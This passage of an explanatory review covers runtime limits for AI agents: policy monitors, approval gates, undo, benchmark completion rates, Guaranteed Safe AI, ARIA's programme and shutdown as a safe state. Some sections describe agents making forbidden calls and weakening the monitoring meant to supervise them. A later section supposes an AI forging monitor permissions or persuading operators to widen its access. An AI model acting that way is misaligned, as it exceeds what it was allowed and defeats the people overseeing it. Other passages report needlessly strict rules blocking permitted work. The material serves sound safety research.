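- *Rules on individual actions* restrict how it uses a permitted tool. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, wrote an airline's policy as logical formulas. One of them requires that before every cancellation, the agent has checked the same reservation and found that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it.
- *Limits on data flow* control where a value may come from or go to. Another of the airline formulas requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot invent it.
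- *Spending caps* limit a running total. In an example from Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. A further purchase of 70 breaks the cap, but software can propose 40 instead if the task allows a smaller amount.
- *Approval requirements* make the agent wait until a person agrees to a step, usually one that is hard to reverse.

Fixed permissions suit an agent with one job but work badly for a general assistant, as Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sapien*. An assistant should send money when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Their system therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model normally sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so nothing the agent reads later can influence the policy. If the user asks for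 a refund to whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, then allows it to pay only a sender and an amount on that list. A plain list of permitted tools could not express this rule, because nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent has read the transactions.

### How a monitor checks one action

Sankar and colleagues place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor allows a call only if

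(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error)

In their main example, an agent serves a customer who wants to exchange an item from a shop:

1. The agent proposes the exchange and charges the price difference to a gift card.
2. The monitor looks up the facts in the shop's own database and in its record of earlier steps. It does not accept the agent's word, or text that the agent has read, as evidence.
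3. Exchanges are a permitted type of action, but two requirements fail. The card does not belong to the customer's account, and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.
4. The monitor blocks the call. It tells the agent which rules failed and suggests asking the customer to confirm.
5. The customer confirms on a trusted screen. The confirmation applies only to this exact exchange, and the agent can use it only once.
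6. The agent proposes a corrected exchange, and the monitor allows it. It records the call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat the exchange while the result is unknown.

Here the agent has to respond to a blocked call by asking a question. Other monitors prompt a person directly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are, and its gate requests approval for any action whose effects can't be exactly reversed.

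An approval can also go out of date if the agent changes the amount or the account changes after a person has agreed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, therefore tie each approval to one fully specified action and check it again at the moment of use. Missing, expired or contradictory evidence never counts as permission. In each of 100 trials of their prototype, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at once, and exactly one succeeded.

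Sankar and colleagues proved that their monitor allows a call only if the formal policy allows it. The proof assumes that the monitor receives correct facts and that every consequential call passes through it. The proof therefore does not cover an agent that can reach its tools by another route or alter the monitor.

### Can anyone define the limits correctly?

Safety researchers at the University of York argue that nobody can tell where a large model's safe behaviour ends. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a tank bursts, but no comparable number separates a language model's safe answers from its harmful ones. The researchers add that a guard built from the same model may fail on the same inputs, as the A330's backup computer did.

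In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI's behaviour match human intentions. They compared the techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in the AI's abilities or an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

The three techniques that require the fewest resources shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three depend on the same basic training process and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A method that adjusts a model's internal representations had fewer, different weaknesses.

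Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. It leaves out monitors that work while the AI is running, which they consider promising because such monitors differ from the training techniques. Their argument therefore counts against a guard that resembles the model it guards, but hardly against a short program that compares a refund with a booking.

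Guards made from language models do have trouble separating violations from harmless requests. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested several on the same proposed actions. One blocked few harmless requests but missed more violations. Another blocked many harmless requests, and at least one other guard still missed fewer violations. A guard trained specially for the task let violations through in about 8% of the cases designed to provoke them.

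The best reply to the York researchers is that a limit on actions can be exact even where a limit on meaning cannot. A program can check whether a refund matches the price of a booking by comparing two numbers, but it has no such test for whether an email fairly summarizes a document. Tiffany and colleagues accept that some properties cannot be specified exactly, and use a language model to judge only those. The model answers a narrow yes-or-no question, and its answer can only make the policy stricter. If the policy permits one email to Alice after the agent has read a certain file, the model may wrongly approve a poor summary, but the email can still go only to Alice.

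This resembles the layered design that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for cars, in which the last layer is conventional software. The exact layer still leaves a large gap. Sankar and colleagues point out that their monitor checks tool calls but not replies, so it cannot stop a medical agent from giving advice that ignores a patient's allergy.

An exact rule can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a set of executable rules is a specification and does not prove that the policy is complete. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank where an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The comparison was exact, but a rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, so the wrong spellings were compared.

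Writing the rules takes a moderate amount of work. Sankar et al. covered 43 tools with 45 rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected. He et al. needed a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, and later corrected some rules and added others they had missed. These are ordinary programming errors, which people can find by testing and review. The objection that envelopes are hard to define is therefore much weaker for an agent's actions than for its words.

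### How many tasks do agents still complete?

Several research groups gave agents the same tasks with and without enforced limits. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Toolathlon consists of long tasks in ordinary software. DTap tests whether agents resist manipulation, but it also includes harmless tasks.

| Tasks | Models | Limits | Completed without limits | Completed with limits |
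|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Five Qwen models | Fixed rules, with reasons for each refusal (Sankar and colleagues) | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap, harmless tasks | The same five | Permission to read only (Sankar and colleagues) | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | Four Gemini and Claude models | A new policy for each task (Tiffany and colleagues) | 45 of 80 runs | 43 of 80 runs |
| τ²-bench, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed rules and a checked plan (He and colleagues) | 64% | 88% |
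| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed rules and a checked plan (He and colleagues) | 30.2% | 18.6% |

The DTap result shows the over-constraint objection at its strongest. The agents could read records but not change them, so tasks that required changes failed. The success rate stayed at about 75% on the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required changes. The drop in success came from permissions that did not fit the job, and a monitor that enforced better permissions would have avoided much of it.

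With fitting rules, the loss on τ²-bench was small enough to be due to chance. The loss was larger when the monitor refused calls without giving a reason. The success rate then fell to 68.9%, and agents often repeated the blocked call. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the smaller models, made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions when it got no reasons, compared with 144 blocked attempts at 104 different actions when it did.

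Some refusals were unnecessary. Sankar and colleagues made two of their rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and those two alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls the monitor stopped. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something.

Limits can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a wrong action may corrupt a database without any error message, leaving the agent unable to complete the task. Blocking the action keeps the task recoverable. He and colleagues also have the agent write a plan first, and software checks the plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool. When the monitor blocks a step, the agent can return to the plan for another route.

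This probably explains most of the gain on the airline tasks, because guards without a checked plan did not produce the gain. On the shop's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% with no guard, between 35.1% and 44.7% with three other guard systems, and 90.4% with the checked plan. The plan also raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, since the agent had to make a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

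On Toolathlon, the same method lowered the share of completed tasks from 30.2% to 18.6%, a drop of almost two-fifths. Without limits, however, the agent broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed, and it completed only 11.6% of all tasks without a violation. A company that cares about the rules would therefore prefer the agent with limits, and the drop would be a loss only to a company that does not.

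Finer limits don't necessarily block more useful work than crude ones. Tiffany and colleagues compared their policies with a plain list of permitted tools for each task. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, agents completed one to five fewer tasks under their policies than without limits, depending on the model, and at most two fewer under the plain lists. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the plain lists did worse overall. A list allows a tool for every purpose or for none, so the model that wrote the lists often left out a sensitive tool that the agent turned out to need. A finer policy can avoid this choice, for example by allowing emails to only one address. The finer policies also ruled out about twice as many of the harmful outcomes tested on Toolathlon (64.6% against 32.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash).

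The policies failed mostly because they relied on wrong guesses about the data. In one case a policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". The language model had written the policy before anyone looked at the database, so it could not have checked the name.

### Delay and approvals

A monitor made of ordinary code adds almost no delay. *NOMOS* (2026) reports decisions within microseconds. A guard that used a language model to read the whole conversation before each change lengthened simulated airline tasks by 74% on average.

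Approvals take up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench, and counted how often their gate would have required a person's approval. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have done so 1,904 times, or about once in every five tool calls. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without needing approval. If each decision took 20 seconds, an agent doing 1,000 such tasks a day would take up almost nine hours of a person's time.

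A gate that required approval for only the most severe actions would have produced 1,087 approval requests. But it would have paused only 9 of the 29 harmful actions that Waghmare and Sufi could identify, while the stricter gate would have paused all 29. Nobody answered the requests in the replay, so it doesn't show whether people would read them carefully or approve them out of habit.

### Halting and undoing

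An agent can fail safely by halting, undoing what it has done or handing the task to a person. The plans of He and colleagues include halting states for this purpose. For example, a plan to cancel a flight looks up the booking and ends in one of two ways. Either the agent cancels the reservation, or it finds that the rules forbid this and leaves the reservation unchanged. Software also checks that the plan cannot get stuck. If g₁ to gₙ are the conditions for the possible next steps, at least one of them must be true in every situation that can arise:

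situation ⇒ (g₁ or g₂ or … or gₙ)

This is the agent's version of the rule that a car must have a safe way onward from every permitted state.

Halting is enough if the agent has not changed anything yet. Otherwise someone may have to undo its work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own memory from the changes it has made in the world. Engineers can restore the memory from a saved copy, but restoring it does not recall an email. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes:

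| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Creating a database table, which may leave a trace after deletion | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending information to outsiders | Never act alone |

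They gave draft labels to 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. But when one of them used an AI's suggestions to review 148 of the labels, he agreed with only 75 and mostly chose a more severe class for the rest. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change before anyone reversed it, which makes "irreversible" hard to define.

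Undoing an agent's action can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a colleague edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's changes. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

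Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep a lasting memory and found a way to roll back changes in 27 of them. Fewer still had a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists rollback as the most demanding way to interrupt an agent, because every tool must have an action that reverses its effects.

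### What a half-finished task leaves behind

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight and refund the fare. If the monitor halts the agent after the cancellation, the customer has neither a flight nor a refund. Each action was within the rules, but the halt left the customer worse off than if the agent had finished the task or never started it.

In one remedy, borrowed from databases, engineers define a compensating action for each step, and the software runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that work this way, and proposes working out the recovery steps in advance so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. But compensation can't always restore the original state. The airline may have sold the seat to someone else, and a second email can correct the first but can't make anyone forget it. *Task-State Governance*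 (2026) therefore has the undo screen mark the steps that software can't reverse, so that users don't rely on undo for those steps.

If the connection breaks after an agent orders a payment but before it receives a reply, the agent does not know whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying can create a duplicate, and recommends treating the result as unknown until the payment service supplies evidence. Sankar and colleagues' monitor does this by continuing to count the payment against the budget and not retrying it automatically. Waiting and checking is the safe response, but it takes time and may delay a payment that never went through.

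### Envelopes in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The model claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* names both an envelope and a safe state. The system is safe inside a validated envelope, and on leaving it the system halts, reduces its service or hands over to a person. For the money-laundering agent, engineers could divide this claim into three:

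1. The agent takes only permitted actions. A proof about the monitor could support this, together with tests showing that the agent has no other route to its tools.
2. The rules cover the dangers and the law. This needs expert review and a wide range of test cases.
3. When a check fails, the agent stops, passes the case to a person and leaves no report half filed. Engineers could test this by interrupting the agent at every step.

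The first claim is the easiest to support. For the second, Tuan and Sanyal generated test cases from a formal description of each industry and its regulations. These covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on imaginary users, so about half remained untested. The third claim is difficult to support if the agent has to decide for itself when to hand over. In Tuan and Sanyal's envelope, the agent hands over when its confidence falls below a threshold, which won't happen if the model is confident but wrong.

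Classical safety cases assume that a design stays fixed after approval, but a supplier may update a language model without telling the company that rents it. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate applies to one version of an agent, so an update would require new tests. A proof about a separate monitor would remain valid because it does not depend on the model. However, the updated model might propose forbidden actions more often, and the company would then complete fewer tasks or need more people to answer the model's requests.

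## Can a general-purpose AI be given a formal envelope or a safe state?

Nobody has yet written a formal envelope that covers everything a general-purpose AI might do. The agents that cancel flights or look for money laundering have narrow jobs, and an airline or a regulator had already written most of their rules. A general-purpose AI has no fixed job, so its envelope would have to describe harm in the world at large. Shutdown can serve as its safe state, but only while people can still stop the AI in time and manage without it.

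### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The main attempt at such an envelope is Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and his co-authors introduced in 2024. It has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can inspect, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

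RSS has the same components on a small scale. Its world model is the equations for two braking cars, its specification is that the rear car must not hit the front one, and its proof fits on a page or two. Guaranteed Safe AI would extend the method to far larger systems and use AI to do much of the work.

Suppose an AI plans which power stations should run tomorrow. A *gatekeeper* would stand between the AI and the electricity grid:

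1. The AI proposes a schedule, together with a proof that it is safe.
2. The world model supplies the range of weather, demand and equipment failures that the proof has to cover.
3. The verifier checks that the chance of a blackout stays within the specified limit.
4. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper releases the schedule. If not, conventional software continues to run the grid.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme that pursues these ideas, gives one form that a specification could take. It limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The gatekeeper would then admit an action *a* only with a proof that

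P(harm | a) − P(harm | no action) ≤ ε

Both probabilities come from the world model, and ε is the greatest added risk that people accept.

### Answers to the two objections, and the critics' replies

Supporters answer the definitional objection partly by narrowing the question. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post, argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating entire human bodies, each with some 36 trillion cells, for years. A reader replied that this is a straw man, because the proposal was to check whether someone is using DNA synthesis to make something harmful. That check works for known pathogens, since a machine can compare each order with a list, but for a sequence that nobody has seen before, it still requires working out whether the sequence is harmful, which is the difficulty the post raised.

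Supporters also point out that a guarantee can be a limit on a probability rather than a certainty. Critics doubt that this helps much. They argue that proving with even 50% confidence that an AI will not escape human control would require a model almost as detailed as proving it with near certainty. This seems right where harm could come through a long chain of human decisions, but it is wrong for simpler systems, where a crude model can give a useful limit. For example, engineers don't need to simulate the water in a tank to know that it cannot rise faster than the inlet pipe allows.

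The answer to the over-constraint objection is that the AI may use any method to find its plan, as long as the plan comes with a proof of safety. The proof could also cover performance. Ammann expects such guarantees to let people entrust AI with work they otherwise wouldn't, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

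But a gatekeeper blocks every safe action for which nobody has found a proof, and uncertainty in the world model makes this worse. Ammann wants the models to include Knightian uncertainty, which can't be expressed as a single probability. Suppose people accept an added risk of 0.1%, and the model can only narrow an action's added risk to between 0.01% and 2%. The gatekeeper has to block the action, although its risk may be only a tenth of the limit.

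Bloomfield and Rushby regard Guaranteed Safe AI as speculative. They object that nobody can show that a car's model of its surroundings is accurate, and this objection is stronger for a model of how an AI might affect society. Harsher criticism appears in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where one commenter calls most of the ideas immature, or dependent on AIs so capable that the plan would no longer matter, but thinks the part on software security is worth saving. The discussion also includes the objection that better software security, though welcome, is not really a plan for AI safety.

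### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in that direction. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely than before and has shifted the aim to making society more resilient.

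ARIA had also set aside £18 million to train specialised AI models for the work, but it cancelled that part and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He therefore expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

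ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects in which AI would have controlled physical systems, though the first-round projects continue. One of these has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them. Eight newer projects, which share £22 million, test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

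Cybersecurity is a sensible place to look for early results because the world model is unusually exact there. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of the processor, so there are no physical conditions, such as ice or worn brakes, to estimate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* (2026) describes formal methods as proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification", which is a safety envelope for software. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The work needed for a proof grew steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI can change this.

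Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Such a firewall would protect people from some of the harm an AI might do, whoever controls the AI, but it would not put an envelope around the AI itself. ARIA has given up the round of projects that would have tested the idea most directly.

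### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a specification of harm, and Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete one is impossible. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The first quantity is the entropy of O,

H(O) = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the two classes and p is the probability of each. It measures, in bits, how uncertain we are whether something is harmful before we consult the specification. The second quantity is the mutual information,

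I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

which measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Here H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains. Young's theorem states that some always does:

I(O;I) < H(O)

The first step of the proof assumes what the theorem is meant to prove. That step is that harm contains information the specification lacks, because harm is external to the specification. The second step is that a perfect specification would determine harm fully, which contradicts the first. But something can be outside a specification and still be fully described by it. For example, the fall of a coin is external to a written record of it, but a correct record captures the one bit of information in the toss.

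Young's better argument concerns the meaning of "harm". Some people use the word to mean physical injury, while others include emotional distress or economic damage. Young calls this spread of meanings *semantic entropy* and calculates it with the same formula, where p is the share of people who hold each meaning. It is zero if everyone agrees and about 1.58 bits if three meanings are equally common. If people mean different things by harm, no formula can match what all of them mean.

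Even if we accept the theorem, it excludes only an exact boundary. Suppose an AI can take 100 equally likely actions, of which 10 are harmful, so that H(O) is 0.47 bits. We can then compare four rules:

| Rule | Harmful actions permitted | Safe actions forbidden | I(O;I) in bits | I(O;I) / H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid exactly the 10 harmful actions | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Forbid 9 of the harmful actions | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 83% |
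| Forbid the 10 harmful actions and 20 safe ones | 0 | 20 | 0.19 | 41% |
| Forbid everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0% |

The theorem excludes only the first rule. The ratio in the last column measures how well a rule predicts harm, and a cautious rule predicts it badly because it also forbids many harmless actions. Young treats the ratio as a measure of alignment and considers systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. That is misleading in this example, because the rule with a ratio of 83% allows a harmful action, while the rules with 41% and 0% do not.

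The objection that envelopes are hard to define therefore becomes, at least in part, the objection that they are too restrictive. If three meanings of harm each rule out a different ten actions, designers can forbid all 30 without deciding which meaning is correct, but they lose 20 safe actions. If the system had only 100 possible actions, ten such meanings would rule out all of them.

The designers of a cautious rule must know that every action it permits is harmless, though they need not know which of the forbidden actions are harmful. Young warns of situations that a system's concepts do not cover, such as new forms of hate speech. A rule that forbids only known harms would permit new forms of hate speech. A rule that permits only actions known to be harmless would block them, but it may leave a general-purpose AI with very few permitted actions.

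Sometimes every choice does harm. In Young's example, an AI in a hospital has to choose between treating one severely injured patient and treating five with moderate injuries. If leaving a patient untreated counts as harm, a cautious rule forbids both choices. Both pass under Ammann's comparison with doing nothing, because neither leaves any patient worse off than if the AI hadn't acted. The specification then doesn't have to rank them. This works only while doing nothing is an acceptable baseline. If the hospital relies on the AI to assign its doctors, doing nothing becomes one of the most harmful choices.

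Young's own recommendations are compatible with a cautious envelope. They include building systems that recognise uncertainty and act carefully when it is high, and researching which harms are easiest to specify. Physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm, which would help explain why envelopes have worked best for aircraft and industrial plant.

### What AI-written proofs change

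In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, followed a day later. If AI can produce and formalise proofs this difficult so quickly, the work of proving properties of an envelope is a much smaller obstacle than it was.

In Ammann's plan, AI does the hard search and a small, trusted program checks the resulting proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. ARIA adds that such a checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests, because the AI has to show that its code is right in every case, not just those tested.

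Easier proofs also make a gatekeeper less restrictive. Suppose 70 of 100 proposed actions are safe, but engineers can prove this for only 20. The gatekeeper blocks the other 50 safe actions, but with better provers it could allow many of them.

They could not correct a wrong model. Let ε now be the proved limit on the probability of harm, and let q be the probability that the world model or the specification is wrong in some way that matters. Then

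P(harm) ≤ ε + q

If a proof bounds the risk at ε, one in a million, but there is a 1% chance, q, that its assumptions about the physical world are wrong, we can be sure only that the risk is no more than about 1%. Tightening ε to one in a billion would hardly change that. A proof about a water tank has such a q because it depends on how fast the tank can fill, which someone has to find out by measuring the pipe. The local smoothing conjecture makes no claim about the physical world, so it has no comparable q apart from the chance that someone translated it into Lean wrongly.

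Ammann accepts that, as proofs become more numerous, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that help people inspect both, for example by searching for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. People who receive a proof also need reason to believe it applies to the system in use. Ishii's proof, for example, did not always apply to the Autoware software.

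AI could draft the world model and the specification too. This would save a lot of work, but people would again have to trust the AI, since no proof checker can compare a model with the world. Ammann treats how much AI can help as an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are. A specification also includes choices about acceptable risk, which a proof cannot make, and ARIA has asked social scientists to study how the people affected could make them.

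### Shutdown as the safe state

If nobody can define the envelope well enough, developers might still rely on switching the AI off. This works like stopping a train only under four conditions:

- A person or a program notices the trouble while stopping can still help.
- The command reaches every copy of the AI.
- The harm stops when the AI does.
- People can manage without the AI while it is off.

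A company that runs its AI only in its own data centres can meet the second condition. But once it publishes the model for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies. ARIA gave this as a reason for changing its programme, which had begun on the assumption that companies might keep high-risk models from becoming openly available.

The third condition fails when the harm is already under way. A malicious program that an AI has released will keep spreading after the AI stops, and instructions for making a weapon stay with whoever received them. A limit on actions has an advantage here because it can block the release.

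The fourth condition weakens as people come to depend on the AI. Let p be the probability that the AI is causing serious harm, D the harm that a shutdown would still prevent, and C the harm that the shutdown itself would do. Stopping is the better choice if

p × D > C

If C is a thousandth of D, operators should stop the AI once their suspicion, p, reaches 0.1%. If hospitals, banks and power companies then come to rely on the AI, so that C rises to half of D, operators should wait until p passes 50%, and by then it may be too late. Delay also raises the threshold. If C is a tenth of the total harm, the threshold starts at 10% but rises to 50% once four-fifths of that harm can no longer be prevented.

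Like an aircraft in flight, an AI in this position would have to be fail-operational. Its operators could keep a second AI ready, but two models built in similar ways may fail on the same problems. Conventional software and trained staff are less likely to share the AI's faults, but they could take over only some of its work, so it makes more sense to arrange a safe state for each use than for the AI as a whole. A hospital could return to its own procedures and a grid operator to its old control software. Both might need to switch on the same day, because a fault in a widely used model would affect all its users at once, much as the San Francisco power cut affected all of Waymo's cars.

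### When an AI can act on its own monitor

Every fail-safe design depends on the monitor still working when the monitored system fails. In a water tank, separate wiring and instruments mostly ensure this, but a capable AI can find ways around its monitor while pursuing an ordinary task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to supervise them.

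This makes it harder to prove that the AI cannot interfere with its fallback. Besides accidents such as an overloaded computer, engineers have to consider anything a capable AI could do on purpose with the access it has.

Engineers can borrow part of the answer from the railway signal. The AI's computers could run only while a monitor keeps sending them permission, so disabling the monitor would stop the AI. This would not protect against an AI that forges the permission or feeds the monitor false data. Verified software could block some of these attacks, and ARIA is funding cybersecurity projects partly to contain AI agents. Proving that a container is secure is also more manageable than proving that an AI will not cause harm, because the container is a limited piece of software whose permitted connections engineers can list.

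Such a proof would not cover the people in charge of the container. An AI might persuade an operator to grant it wider access, and the specification would then permit what the AI did with that access. The critic's question about how anyone could specify away the manipulation of human psychology therefore applies here too, but with less force, because developers can require several people to approve any change to the monitor and can keep the AI from communicating with them.

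### Resilience

Bloomfield and Rushby think that guards for general-purpose AI can provide only weak assurance. Such a guard has no pressure or distance to measure, so it has to apply broad principles, such as a written constitution or a code of ethics, which requires something like human judgement. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention has shifted from the safe use of AI to safe AI, and argue that it should shift back.

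They also look to *resilience*, the ability of an organisation or a society to withstand failures and recover from them. Resilience does not require anyone to predict how the AI will fail. A hospital that can work from paper records is protected against a faulty AI, a cyberattack and a power cut. Ammann reached a similar position despite starting from a programme meant to prevent failures by proof.

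Bloomfield and Rushby see the limit of resilience in systems that are too important to fail. One practical test is whether users can manage without the AI for as long as it would take to repair or replace it. A hospital that can work on paper for three days can recover if installing another system takes two days, but not if it takes two weeks. The three days will also shrink as staff forget how to use the paper records. Regular drills would slow that loss, but they would also take away some of the efficiency for which the hospital bought the AI.

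Recovery is also impossible after some harms, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. Prevention matters most in these cases, and a few of them are specific enough for a narrow envelope. A DNA synthesiser that blocks every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no general definition of harm, and the block applies whichever AI places the order.
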